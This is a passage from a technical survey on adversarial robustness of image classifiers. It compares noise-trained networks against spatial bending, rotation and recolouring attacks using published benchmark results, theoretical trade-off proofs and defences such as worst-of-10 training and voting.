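| Standard | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| $l_\infty$ noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| $l_\infty$ noise, TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 |
| $l_2$ noise | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |

In the two right-hand columns, all three noise-trained networks stay above 50% accuracy when the attacker recolours the image but fall below 10% when the attacker warps it. They are more accurate under recolouring, which was not part of their training, than under the noise they were trained on.

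That last comparison slightly overstates their robustness. Laidlaw and colleagues used AutoAttack for the noise columns but only a single attack, ReColorAdv, for recolouring. ReColorAdv also limits its colour changes to a small range, meant to keep them invisible. A network that withstands it may still fail when an attacker shifts every hue by a third of the colour wheel, so "partly robust to colour changes" here means robust to modest changes.

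The effect of ReColorAdv on noise-trained networks also depends on the colour space. When Laidlaw and Feizi ran the attack in RGB, their noise-trained network kept 74.9% accuracy and a TRADES network kept 81.3%, only 3 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. In CIELUV, the same networks kept 50.6% and 59.2%. The two versions were almost equally effective against the undefended network, cutting its accuracy to 5.9% in RGB and 3.0% in CIELUV, so a tester who tried only RGB would have thought noise training nearly solved the problem.

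Laidlaw and colleagues also report each network's average accuracy over the attacks it was not trained against. They give 19.6% for the plain $l_\infty$-trained network, but its three accuracies (19.2%, 4.8% and 54.5%) average 26.2%. The reported average is their sum divided by four instead of three. The averages for the other two noise-trained networks are too low in the same way, which makes noise training look somewhat worse than the individual results do.

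### Why the stAdv figures disagree

An accuracy of 4.8% means that stAdv fooled the $l_\infty$-trained network on 94% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack. In the 2018 tests, the success rate on PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks was 32% to 49%. More than one difference in setup probably contributes to the gap.

The 2018 attack, stAdv, was targeted, so it succeeded only if the network predicted one chosen wrong class, whereas any error counted as a success for the later attacks. This difference hardly matters against an undefended network, where stAdv reached nearly every target, but it can matter a great deal against a network that resists attack.

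stAdv also had a smoothness penalty in 2018 but no limit on displacement. A penalty can stop the attack from succeeding when the network is hard to fool. Suppose that the correct class leads the target by 10 logits, and that overcoming this lead takes a flow field with a smoothness penalty of 400. With the weight of 0.05 that Xiao and colleagues used, that field adds 20 to the objective, so the solver does better by leaving the image alone and accepting a loss of 10. A limit works differently, because the attacker can use the whole allowance at no cost.

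It is also unclear which networks the 2018 attack had access to. Xiao and colleagues call the setting white-box, but their description could mean that they created the altered images using the undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. They did this in one illustration, where three attacks each altered a photograph of a cinema so that Inception-v3 classified it as a "missile". An adversarially trained Inception-v3 classified the two noisy versions as "cinema" but still classified the spatially distorted one as a "missile". If they produced all the results in the table this way, the table measures how well the images transfer to another network, and an attacker with full access to the defended networks would do better.

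The noise columns support the suspicion that the 2018 tests were weak in general. The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on only 13.9% of images against the PGD-trained wide ResNet, while Mądry and colleagues had already fooled a network of similar design on 47.5% of the images it otherwise labelled correctly. Networks trained on one-step FGSM noise also withstood the Carlini and Wagner attack better than PGD-trained ones, even though Mądry and colleagues had found that such training gave no robustness to PGD at this noise limit.

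The number of steps explains less of the difference. When Laidlaw and Feizi ran the Adam optimiser for 300 steps instead of 100, accuracy under stAdv fell from 17.8% to 16.0% for the noise-trained network and from 30.9% to 26.6% for TRADES. These drops are far too small to explain the difference between a 49% success rate and a 94% one.

The networks differed as well. Laidlaw and Feizi started from an ordinary ResNet-32 and trained it further on batches that were half unaltered images and half adversarial ones. Its accuracy under noise was 30.6%, compared with 49.0% for the later ResNet-50, but it did better under stAdv (16.0% against 4.8%). So across these two papers, the network that was more robust to noise was less robust to bending, although differences in the attack may also help explain this.

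The lower accuracy figures deserve more weight, because a failed attack may have been too weak, while an attack that succeeds within its limits shows that the network is vulnerable. Accuracy under stAdv also depends on how far the attacker may bend the image, so a figure reported without that limit means little.

### Photographs at roughly matched visibility

The CIFAR-10 limits for noise, bending and recolouring came from separate papers, so one attack might do more damage only because it changes the image more. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced this problem on ImageNet-100 by using the medium limits from their viewer study. The first column of figures shows how often viewers noticed each attack's changes, and the others show accuracy, all in per cent.

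| Attack | Noticed by viewers | Standard training | $l_\infty$-trained | $l_2$-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 |
| $l_\infty$ noise | 11 | 0.0 | 55.7 | 46.1 |
| $l_2$ noise | 12 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 41.0 |
| JPEG | 16 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 56.6 |
| stAdv | 17 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 |
| ReColorAdv | 42 | 2.4 | 37.5 | 31.2 |
| All five (union accuracy) | – | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 |

The $l_\infty$-trained network shows the same pattern seen on CIFAR-10, with 37.5% accuracy under recolouring and 4.6% under bending. ReColorAdv's medium limit is too large for a fair comparison, but a smaller limit should raise accuracy under recolouring and widen the gap between the two attacks.

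For the $l_2$-trained network the gap is much narrower, at 31.2% against 22.8%. It resists bending far better than the $l_\infty$-trained network, but loses about 6 points of accuracy on unaltered photographs. Its 22.8% is poor but not close to zero, so the claim that noise training hardly helps against spatial attacks is too strong here. The advantage barely appears on CIFAR-10, where the $l_2$-trained network kept 7.8% under stAdv. This experiment did not rotate or shift whole photographs.

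$l_2$ noise alone cuts the $l_\infty$-trained network's accuracy to 3.7%, so its union accuracy would be below 4% even without the spatial and colour attacks. Its union accuracy of 0.5% is therefore weak evidence about those attacks. The $l_2$-trained network, however, has its lowest accuracy under stAdv, a spatial attack.

### Do the same images fail under every attack?

The five attacks flip partly different images, so adding an attack to the list can noticeably lower the share that survives all of them. For the $l_2$-trained network, that share (the union accuracy) is 12.3%. If the vulnerable images overlapped as much as possible, it would be 22.8%, the same as under stAdv alone. The measured figure is roughly midway between that and the 2% or so expected if the attacks succeeded independently on the images that the network labels correctly.

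Laidlaw and colleagues compared $l_2$ noise with stAdv, which bends the image, on ImageNet-100 and found only partial overlap between the images that each attack could cause to be misclassified. Nearly all the images vulnerable to either attack were also vulnerable to LPA, which can make any change within an LPIPS limit. LPA reduced the accuracy of the $l_\infty$-trained network to 0.0% and that of the $l_2$-trained network to 0.5%.

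The images vulnerable to noise only partly overlap with those vulnerable to spatial attacks, so accuracy under noise does not identify the images on which a classifier is safe. A photograph that survives every noise attack in the test may still be misclassified after a slight bend.

### Noise, bending and colour together

Union accuracy is defined for an attacker who picks one attack per image. An attacker can also apply several attacks to the same image, and this lowers the accuracy of noise-trained networks the most. Laidlaw and Feizi tried every combination of CIELUV recolouring, stAdv and $l_\infty$ noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 300 steps.

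| Attack | Undefended | Noise-trained | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Colour | 3.0 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Noise | 0.0 | 30.6 | 53.6 |
| stAdv | 0.9 | 16.0 | 26.6 |
| Colour and stAdv | 0.8 | 11.7 | 17.5 |
| Colour and noise | 0.0 | 8.9 | 22.0 |
| stAdv and noise | 0.0 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 2.2 | 5.7 |

TRADES does better than plain noise training under every attack. Part of the advantage may come from network size, since the TRADES examples in the paper come from a wide ResNet, which is much larger than the ResNet-32 in the other columns.

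Recolouring and noise each leave the TRADES network above 50% accuracy, but together they reduce it to 22.0%. Recolouring alone lowers accuracy by 25.2 points and noise alone by 30.8, so choosing the better attack for each image would leave at least 28.4%, even if the two attacks flipped entirely different images. The combined attack leaves 6.4 points less, so at least 6.4% of the test images withstood each attack separately but failed under both together. The paper's theorem shows that combining the attacks can produce images that neither can produce alone, and these figures are good evidence that some of those images fool a classifier.

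The partial robustness to colour holds if the attacker only recolours the image, but most of it disappears once the attacker also adds noise at a level the network was trained to withstand. When the attacker already uses bending and noise, adding colour lowers TRADES's accuracy only from 8.6% to 5.7%.

These accuracies under combined attacks may still be too high, because more than 300 attack steps might lower them further. Increasing the steps from 100 to 300 barely changed the TRADES network's accuracy under noise alone (53.8% to 53.6%), but lowered it from 29.0% to 22.0% under colour and noise, and from 23.2% to 17.5% under colour and stAdv.

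Engstrom and colleagues combined noise with rotations and shifts and found that the drops in accuracy roughly add up. If noise of a given size lowers a network's accuracy by 20 points and the worst rotation lowers it by 30, the two together lower it by about 50. Noise training also failed to help against rotation, and they take both results as evidence that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate.

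### ImageNet-UA: attacks that the defender did not expect

A defence can look good because its designers tested it on the attack they had trained against. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to measure performance on other attacks. The original version has six:

- **$L_1$**, noise with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes;
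- **Elastic**, a variant of stAdv;
- **JPEG**, which changes the frequency coefficients of the compressed image;
- **Fog** and **Snow**, which draw simulated weather over the picture;
- **Gabor**, which covers it with a striped texture.

Elastic is the only spatial attack among them, and none recolours the image as ReColorAdv does. Elastic starts from a displacement for each pixel, caps both components at $\varepsilon$, and then smooths the field with a Gaussian filter about 3 pixels wide.

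Kang and colleagues run each attack $A$ at six strengths and compare the classifier with the best that adversarial training against that same attack can do:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

$\text{Acc}$ is the classifier's accuracy at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\text{ATA}$ is the highest accuracy that a network trained on the attack reached at that strength. If a classifier's six accuracies add up to 150 and the corresponding ATA values add up to 300, its UAR is 50. The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six attacks. Because it is measured relative to ATA, an mUAR of 42 does not mean that the classifier labels 42% of attacked images correctly.

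One network trained on $l_2$ noise seemed to withstand Elastic when the deformation was small, but its robustness did not carry over to larger deformations. Testing only at a single small strength would have led to the wrong conclusion that training on $l_2$ noise had made the network robust to Elastic.

The table shows how the scores on ImageNet-100 changed as the $l_\infty$ limit in training rose.

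| Training limit (of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | UAR for $l_\infty$ noise | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Noise training up to a limit of 4 improves robustness to both $l_\infty$ noise and unexpected attacks. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 makes the network more robust to $l_\infty$ noise but less robust to the six other attacks. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the network fitting itself to one kind of change at the expense of others. A researcher who looked only at the noise score would choose 16 and get a classifier less robust to the other attacks than one trained with a limit of 4.

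Training on $l_2$ noise did better, with a best mUAR of 50.7. Lower accuracy on unaltered images doesn't fully explain the gain, because an $l_2$-trained network with 82.3% accuracy on those images and an mUAR of 46.8 beat the $l_\infty$-trained network at a limit of 8 on both measures. The gains extended to Elastic, Snow and Gabor, but not to Fog. Laidlaw and colleagues also found on ImageNet-100 that $l_2$ training helped more against bending.

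Training on both kinds of noise at once took twice the computation of $l_2$ training and raised the best mUAR only to 50.9. By comparison, networks trained directly on one of the attacks reached a UAR above 80 against it, and often above 90.

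## Why robustness to bounded noise does not carry over

Noise-trained classifiers keep much of their accuracy when an attacker recolours an image slightly, but lose nearly all of it when the attacker bends or rotates the image. Part of the explanation is that the changed images lie outside the set that noise training covers, which follows from simple arithmetic. Researchers have also proved that robustness to noise can conflict with robustness to colour changes or rotations, though only in simplified models. In experiments on real images, the conflicts are weaker and less regular. Explanations based on the features that networks use, or on the spatial frequencies in the changes, are still conjecture.

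### Changes outside the trained set

Suppose that an edit brightens every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 25 levels. The image has 3,072 values, so the $l_2$ size of the change is

$$\frac{25}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.4.$$

The usual $l_2$ limit is 1 or less, which allows changing every pixel value equally by fewer than 5 levels. The edit's $l_\infty$ size is three times the usual limit of 8/255.

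Bending an image takes it outside the ball even sooner. At an edge where the grey level jumps by 200, moving a pixel by $t$ pixels changes its value by $200t$ levels, so any displacement above 0.04 pixels exceeds the 8/255 bound. A half-pixel displacement changes the value by 100 levels, more than twelve times the bound.

Widening the ball until it covers these edits would also let in changes that can erase the image. An $l_2$ limit restricts only the overall size of a change, so a ball that includes the 25-level brightening also includes every noise pattern with a root-mean-square size of 25 levels. If a foggy photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 25 levels, one of those patterns turns it into a blank grey rectangle.

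A noise limit large enough to cover these edits would also allow noise that erases an ordinary photograph. The two rotated CIFAR-10 images that Sharif and colleagues measured were at least 15.8 from the originals in $l_2$ distance. An image of ordinary contrast, with a standard deviation of 64 levels, is only 13.9 from a blank rectangle of its average grey. In $l_\infty$, moving a 200-level edge by a full pixel requires a limit of 200/255, and any limit above one half allows every image to be changed into the same grey rectangle. No classifier can label that rectangle as both a frog and a truck, so training against all changes within such a limit has no good solution. Gilmer and colleagues also reject a larger limit, because images equally far from an original can range from near-copies to obviously damaged pictures.

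The distances explain why noise training gives no guarantee against these edits, but not how badly a network will do on them, because a network can do well on images outside the set it trained on. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, noise training raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 0.4% to over 50%, even though ReColorAdv can change values far beyond the noise limit. Something other than distance must explain why recolouring and bending have such different effects.

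### Noise risk and colour risk to first order

Xie and colleagues compare noise with colour changes through the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $\langle g, \delta \rangle$, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that value. The worst noise of $l_p$ size $\varepsilon$ therefore raises the loss by about

$$\varepsilon \, \|g\|_q, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

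For $l_2$ noise, $q$ is also 2, so the rise is the noise limit times the ordinary length of the gradient.

A colour transformation can move the image only in certain directions. If it has $m$ settings, such as the heights of a tone curve, each setting produces one direction when the attacker changes it slightly. Together these directions span a subspace $V$. The worst colour change of $l_p$ size $\varepsilon_c$ raises the loss by about

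$$\varepsilon_c \, \|g\|_{q;V}, \qquad \|g\|_{q;V} = \sup\{\langle g, z \rangle : z \in V, \; \|z\|_p \le 1\}.$$

This restricted norm is the largest value over a smaller set of directions, so it can never exceed the full norm. Noise training lowers the full norm, which also lowers the upper bound on the damage from a small colour change. At equal $l_p$ size, noise training does help against recolouring. But colour attacks compensate for their restricted directions by making larger changes. ACE changed the most-altered value in a photograph by about 46 levels on average, nearly six times the usual noise limit.

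As a rough calculation shows, the damage an attack can do depends on both its allowed size and the number of directions it can use. Suppose that all 3,072 gradient entries have the same size and random signs. Uniform brightening uses a single direction, along which the entries mostly cancel, so the restricted norm is typically about 1/55 of the full $l_2$ norm. Brightening of size 5.4 then does only about a tenth of the damage of noise of size 1. ACE's three curves have 189 free settings, which raises the fraction to about $\sqrt{189/3072} \approx 0.25$, so ACE at size 5.4 would do about a third more damage than noise of size 1.

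These numbers are only illustrative, because real gradients are not random. But the same count may explain why bending is harder to resist. A flow field has two settings per pixel, or up to 2,048 directions on a CIFAR-10 image. Wherever the image has edges, a bending attack can therefore follow the gradient almost as freely as noise can, and it can change pixel values far more. This conjecture agrees with the measured accuracies, but no experiment has tested it directly.

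The first-order approximation works least well for rotation. It assumes that the loss rises steadily along a direction, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss surface is jagged across rotation angles and translations.

### What colour invariance costs

Xie and colleagues also prove that ignoring colour entirely makes a classifier more sensitive to noise. A classifier has to respond to something in the image, so they require its gradient $g$ to satisfy $\langle g, u \rangle \ge C$, where $u$ is a direction that matters for the task and $C$ is the required response. To first order, the gradient of a colour-invariant classifier must also have no component in $V$.

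An example with two pixel values and $p = 2$ shows the cost. Let $u = (3, 4)$, and let the only colour direction be $(1, 0)$. Without the colour requirement, the shortest gradient that gives the response $C$ points along $u$:

$$g^\star = \frac{C}{25}(3, 4), \qquad \|g^\star\|_2 = \frac{C}{5}.$$

A colour-invariant gradient must have the form $(0, b)$. It gives the required response only if $4b \ge C$, so its length is at least $C/4$. Colour invariance therefore raises the first-order noise risk by at least 25%.

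In general, the minimum rises from $C/\|u\|_p$ to at least $C/\text{dist}_p(u, V)$, where $\text{dist}_p(u, V)$ is the distance from $u$ to the colour subspace $V$. The increase is small if colour hardly matters for telling the classes apart, because $u$ is then nearly perpendicular to $V$, but very large if colour is almost the only difference, as between ripe and unripe tomatoes.

The proof assumes that the changes are small enough for linear approximations of both the loss and the colour transformations, and that the task direction lies partly but not wholly in the colour subspace. The theorem compares the best possible gradients at a single image and does not establish that any network can have those gradients on all its training images. A shift of 46 levels is not small, so for real colour attacks the result is more of a guide than a proof.

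Xie and colleagues say the conflict runs in both directions, but their theorem gives only weak support for the claim that noise robustness harms colour robustness. It shows that the best gradient for noise, $g^\star$, still has a colour component, here $0.12C$. Noise training can raise or lower the colour risk, depending on where the network starts. For example, a gradient of $(0.2C, 0.1C)$ also gives the response $C$, and moving from it to $g^\star$ lowers the colour component from $0.2C$ to $0.12C$. Only a network that already ignores colour would lose colour robustness. Ordinary networks are far from ignoring colour, which is consistent with the improvement that Laidlaw and colleagues measured.

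Xie and colleagues found large imbalances in accuracy when they trained networks on noise and colour attacks together. On CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, a training method called RAMP gave 25.5% accuracy under $l_\infty$ noise and 2.9% under ACE, while another, MNG, gave 4.7% and 30.3%. RAMP's imbalance reversed on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, where it gave 3.3% under noise and 38.4% under ACE. With a different network on CIFAR-10, MNG reached about 40% under both attacks. The training method, the data and the network evidently matter too, and the experiments don't isolate how much of the imbalance comes from the proved conflict.

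### A toy model of noise and rotation

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove a much stronger conflict for rotations and shifts, again in a simplified setting. Each "image" belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and has one strong feature, with average $y$, and $d$ weak features, each with average $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. The weak averages are tiny, since $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for a constant $\alpha$.

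With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.02, so the sign of one weak feature gives the right class only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 varies so little that its sign is right 97.7% of the time. The strong feature has a standard deviation of $1/\alpha = 0.5$, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time.

Noise with an $l_\infty$ limit of $2\eta$, here 0.04, can move the average of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02. The weak features together then indicate the wrong class, while the strong feature hardly changes. A classifier that resists this noise therefore has to rely on the strong feature.

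A rotation or shift can move the strong feature to one of $N$ positions, swapping it with a weak one. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 49$. A classifier that uses the value at the strong feature's usual position then gets a weak feature instead. Searching all 49 positions helps little, because individual weak features vary so much that many look as strong as the real one. The reliable defence against rotation is to use the weak features, which are interchangeable, but noise can reverse them.

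Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for every classifier, the average of the error rate under noise and the error rate under rotations and shifts is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

As $N$ grows, no classifier can do much better on average than one that always gives the same answer.

In this model, rotation affects only one feature, whereas in a photograph it moves whole shapes that remain recognisable. Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like the model's are much simpler than real data. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that networks may still learn superficial statistics with similar properties.

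The same paper's CIFAR-10 results show a much milder conflict. A network trained against noise of up to 4/255 was 71.0% accurate under that noise and about 9% accurate under the full grid of rotations and shifts. One trained against rotations and shifts was about 83% accurate under the grid and 0% under noise. Without a conflict, a single network could match each of these on the attack it was trained against and average about 77%. The best network trained on both attacks averaged 73.0%, about 4 points lower, whereas the toy model would leave it little better than guessing.

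Even those 4 points need not reflect a real conflict. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotated CIFAR-10 images have black gaps at the edges. A program could check for the gaps and send the image to the matching specialist network, which would give the best possible average. Training on both attacks did not produce this simple rule, so part of the loss must come from the training method.

Robustness to each attack alone also doesn't ensure robustness to a mixture of them. When the attacker could split a fixed budget between noise and rotation, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for linear classifiers, splitting a budget between two kinds of $l_p$ noise is no stronger than using only the better one, because half the budget does half the damage. But a rotation with half the range can do more than half the damage, and they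 prove that mixing rotation with noise is strictly stronger than using either alone, under mild conditions on the classifier's weights.

### Random rotations and the order of training

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, study random rotations instead of the worst ones. In their model, the weak features follow a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, and a rotation slides the pattern round. The strong feature sits at the centre, stays there, and has the right sign with probability $p$. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* allows noise of up to $4/\sqrt{d}$, enough to reverse weak averages of $2/\sqrt{d}$. If $A_{\text{noise}}$ and $A_{\text{rot}}$ are a classifier's accuracies under noise and under random rotation, then

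$$A_{\text{rot}} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - A_{\text{noise}}).$$

For $p = 0.9$, a classifier with 95% accuracy under noise can have at most 45% under rotation. But at 85% accuracy under noise, the formula gives 135%, which is no limit. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness cannot both be high, but this holds only for very high accuracies unless the strong feature is unreliable. CIFAR-10 networks have around 50% accuracy under noise, which is far too low for the formula with $p = 0.9$ to limit their accuracy under rotation.

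Their experiments are more informative. The table shows VGG16's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of training. The noise limit is 8/255, and the random rotations go up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Unaltered | Noise | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Rotated images | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Noise | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Noise, then rotated images | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
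| Rotated images, then noise | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Noise on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotated images, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

A network trained in two stages, one on noise and one on rotation, keeps only the robustness it learned in the second. Training on both at the same time gives some robustness to each but lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 54.6%. Gradually raising the noise limit and rotation range during training improves both kinds of robustness and accuracy on unaltered images, so the network could do better than simultaneous training alone had achieved.

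Noise training alone barely changed accuracy under random rotation, from 34.0% to 33.1%. Kamath and colleagues report that rotations leave the predicted label unchanged steadily less often as the noise limit rises, but their measure ignores whether that label is correct. There is clearer evidence that training on rotations reduces robustness to noise. As Kamath and colleagues trained networks on wider rotations, accuracy under faint noise fell, and so did the average distance from a test image to the nearest decision boundary.

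This decline also appeared in group-equivariant networks, whose internal features rotate predictably when the input rotates. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025), however, argues that building such symmetries into a network effectively reduces its sensitivity to adversarial changes. The two positions are compatible if the harm comes from training on widely rotated images rather than from the symmetry itself. Kamath and colleagues also trained their equivariant networks on such images.

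### Bending and rotation respond differently

Sun and colleagues measured how noise training affects each kind of spatial robustness. Their score averages accuracy over attacks of several strengths.

| Dataset | Bending, standard | Bending, noise-trained | Rotation and shift, standard | Rotation and shift, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.4 | 38.2 | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3 | 72.3 | 57.3 | 18.9 |
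| Caltech-256 | 34.6 | 88.0 | 49.7 | 21.7 |

Caltech-256 is a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Noise training raised the bending score on all three datasets, so the theorems about rotation do not extend to bending. A tiny displacement changes pixel values slightly along edges, much as noise does, so it makes sense that training on one helps with the other. The 72.3% on CIFAR-10 is far above the 4.8% that Laidlaw and colleagues measured under stAdv, but the attack settings differed and Sun and colleagues included mild attacks in the average. Both experiments show an improvement over standard training. For bending, the most likely problem is that the attacker is allowed to bend the image more than noise training protects against, not that the two kinds of robustness conflict.

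The method Sun and colleagues use probably exaggerates the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to rotation, which they call fundamental, because it searches for damaging rotations with gradient steps. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Engstrom and colleagues, gradient search also made the noise-trained network look much weaker than the standard one, but the full grid search showed that the two were about equally fragile. The drop from 57.3 to 18.9 could therefore come mostly from the search method. The best evidence that noise training does harm is still the grid search over shifts on MNIST.

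To explain the trade-off, Sun and colleagues looked at saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. They averaged the gradient over 100 slightly noisy copies of each image. Networks trained against noise responded mainly to a few pixels along the outlines of objects. Networks trained against bending also followed outlines, but less cleanly. Those trained against rotation responded to pixels spread over much of the picture, perhaps because an object's parts can appear in many places.

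The maps match the scores in grouping noise with bending, but this is only a correlation. Nobody has forced a network to use denser features and then measured whether its robustness to rotation rises and its robustness to noise falls, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

### Slow changes and fast changes

Bounded noise also has mostly high spatial frequencies, while the colour changes made by ACE have mostly low ones. A Fourier transform describes a change to an image as a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies. Uniform brightening has only the zero frequency, while a checkerboard pattern that alternately raises and lowers pixel values by 8 levels has only the highest.

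Xie and colleagues used t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to compare the changes that five attacks, including stAdv, made to images. When they described each change by its frequencies, the attacks formed five separate clusters, but most of the attacks overlapped when pixel values were used instead.

Noise training may make a network robust to fast changes across an image but leave it vulnerable to slow ones. The noise ball includes some slow changes, such as a uniform shift of 8 levels, but the network seldom trains on them if PGD seldom produces them.

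The measured accuracies don't support frequency as the main explanation. On CIFAR-10, noise training helped more against recolouring than against bending. If frequency alone mattered, it would have helped more against bending, because bending produces thin, abrupt changes along edges, which contain high frequencies, whereas ACE and similar colour attacks produce gradual changes.

The clusters show that a program can tell the attacks apart, but they do not prove that one network cannot resist them all. An attacker can also alter the frequencies. Xie and colleagues tried this against their own defence, TaFD, which sorts images by frequency content before classifying them. For $l_\infty$ noise and ReColorAdv, sorting accuracy fell almost to zero, but the final labels were no less accurate. When they removed the frequency processing and kept the rest of the defence, average accuracy under attack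 fell only from 31.9% to 29.4%. Frequency information helps a defence, but it explains little of why training against noise does not carry over to other attacks.

### Do these attacks only have a bigger budget?

Measured by $l_p$ norms, spatial and colour attacks change the image more than bounded noise does by construction, because a recoloured or bent image within the noise limit would be one of the images that noise training already covers. A sceptic could attribute the attacks' success to this larger change, but comparing them at equal $l_\infty$ size would only repeat part of the noise test.

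It is fairer to compare the attacks by how visible they are, and by that measure the objection fails for bending. In the ImageNet-100 study by Laidlaw and colleagues, viewers noticed the bending only slightly more often than the $l_\infty$ noise, but the $l_\infty$-trained network withstood most of the noise and almost none of the bending. It did just as badly under $l_2$ noise, which was about as hard to see, so it also fails on another kind of noise outside the set used in training.

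The objection is stronger for recolouring. ReColorAdv's changes were far more visible than the noise in that study, and rotations of 30 degrees are also plainly visible. But a larger budget cannot explain why noise training made MNIST networks worse at handling shifts, since the standard and noise-trained networks faced the same shifts.

### Was the noise limit only ever a test problem?

Another objection is that nobody should have expected noise training to give general protection. On this view, an $l_p$ limit defines a well-defined mathematical problem for testing training methods, and Mądry and colleagues presented it as a starting point. A defence that solves this problem hasn't failed just because a different attack succeeds.

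That is fair to papers that claim only robustness within the ball, but Gilmer and colleagues found that much of the literature claimed more. They identified over fifty papers that assumed a random starting image and a limit on the $l_p$ size of the change, and many of these presented their defences as improvements in security. A common example is an altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but they pointed out that an attacker with no knowledge of machine learning could cover the sign or knock it over.

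They call the standard rules "toy games" for this reason, though they accept there may be good reasons besides security to study them. They also doubt that a stop-sign classifier is worth having if it resists faint noise but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Noise training does tend to increase mistakes on ordinary images.

Bounded noise is also limited as a test problem, because progress on it predicts progress against other attacks only up to a point. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, raising the noise limit in training at first improved robustness to other attacks too, but eventually reduced it.

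## Defences built for spatial and colour attacks

Because noise training gives little protection against bending and rotation, researchers have built defences aimed at spatial and colour changes. The simplest defences clean up the image before classification. Others train the classifier on attacked images, and some come with a proof that no permitted change can alter the label.

### Blurring the image or removing its colour

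Xiao and colleagues tested a 3 × 3 averaging filter, which replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its eight neighbours, on images distorted by stAdv. After filtering, the networks labelled 59% to 80% of the MNIST images and 45% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The filter works better against noise, restoring the correct label for roughly 70% of FGSM images and 80% of Carlini and Wagner images.

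stAdv stops with the image close to the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can change the label back. This probably explains the recovery more than the filter itself does. An attacker who knows about the filter can treat it as one more layer of the network, and gradients pass through it easily because averaging is linear. When Xiao and colleagues attacked the network and filter together, stAdv succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

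Removing colour from images does not stop ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, and the attack still cut its accuracy to 4.1%, compared with 3.0% for the colour network. Using greyscale also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.2% to 88.3%. When they trained both networks on ReColorAdv, accuracy under the attack was 38.9% for the greyscale network and 45.8% for the colour one.

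ReColorAdv still works after greyscale conversion because it can change lightness as well as colour. Its function depends on a pixel's whole colour, so it can lighten reds and darken greens that would otherwise have had the same grey level. Greyscale conversion should work far better against an attack such as chroma-shift, which doesn't change brightness, but an attacker can use ReColorAdv instead.

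### Worst-of-10 training and voting

Engstrom and colleagues adapted adversarial training to rotations and shifts, for which gradient search works poorly. Each time an image comes up in training, they run the worst-of-10 attack on it and update the weights on the version with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

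They also had the trained network classify several copies of each image, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and return the most common label. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the training rotation range in brackets.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | CIFAR-10, grid with voting | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, grid with voting |
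|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 76.0 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Random settings (30°) | 90.0 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| Worst of 10 (30°) | 91.3 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Worst of 10 (40°) | 91.0 | 71.2 | 81.5 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 56.2 |

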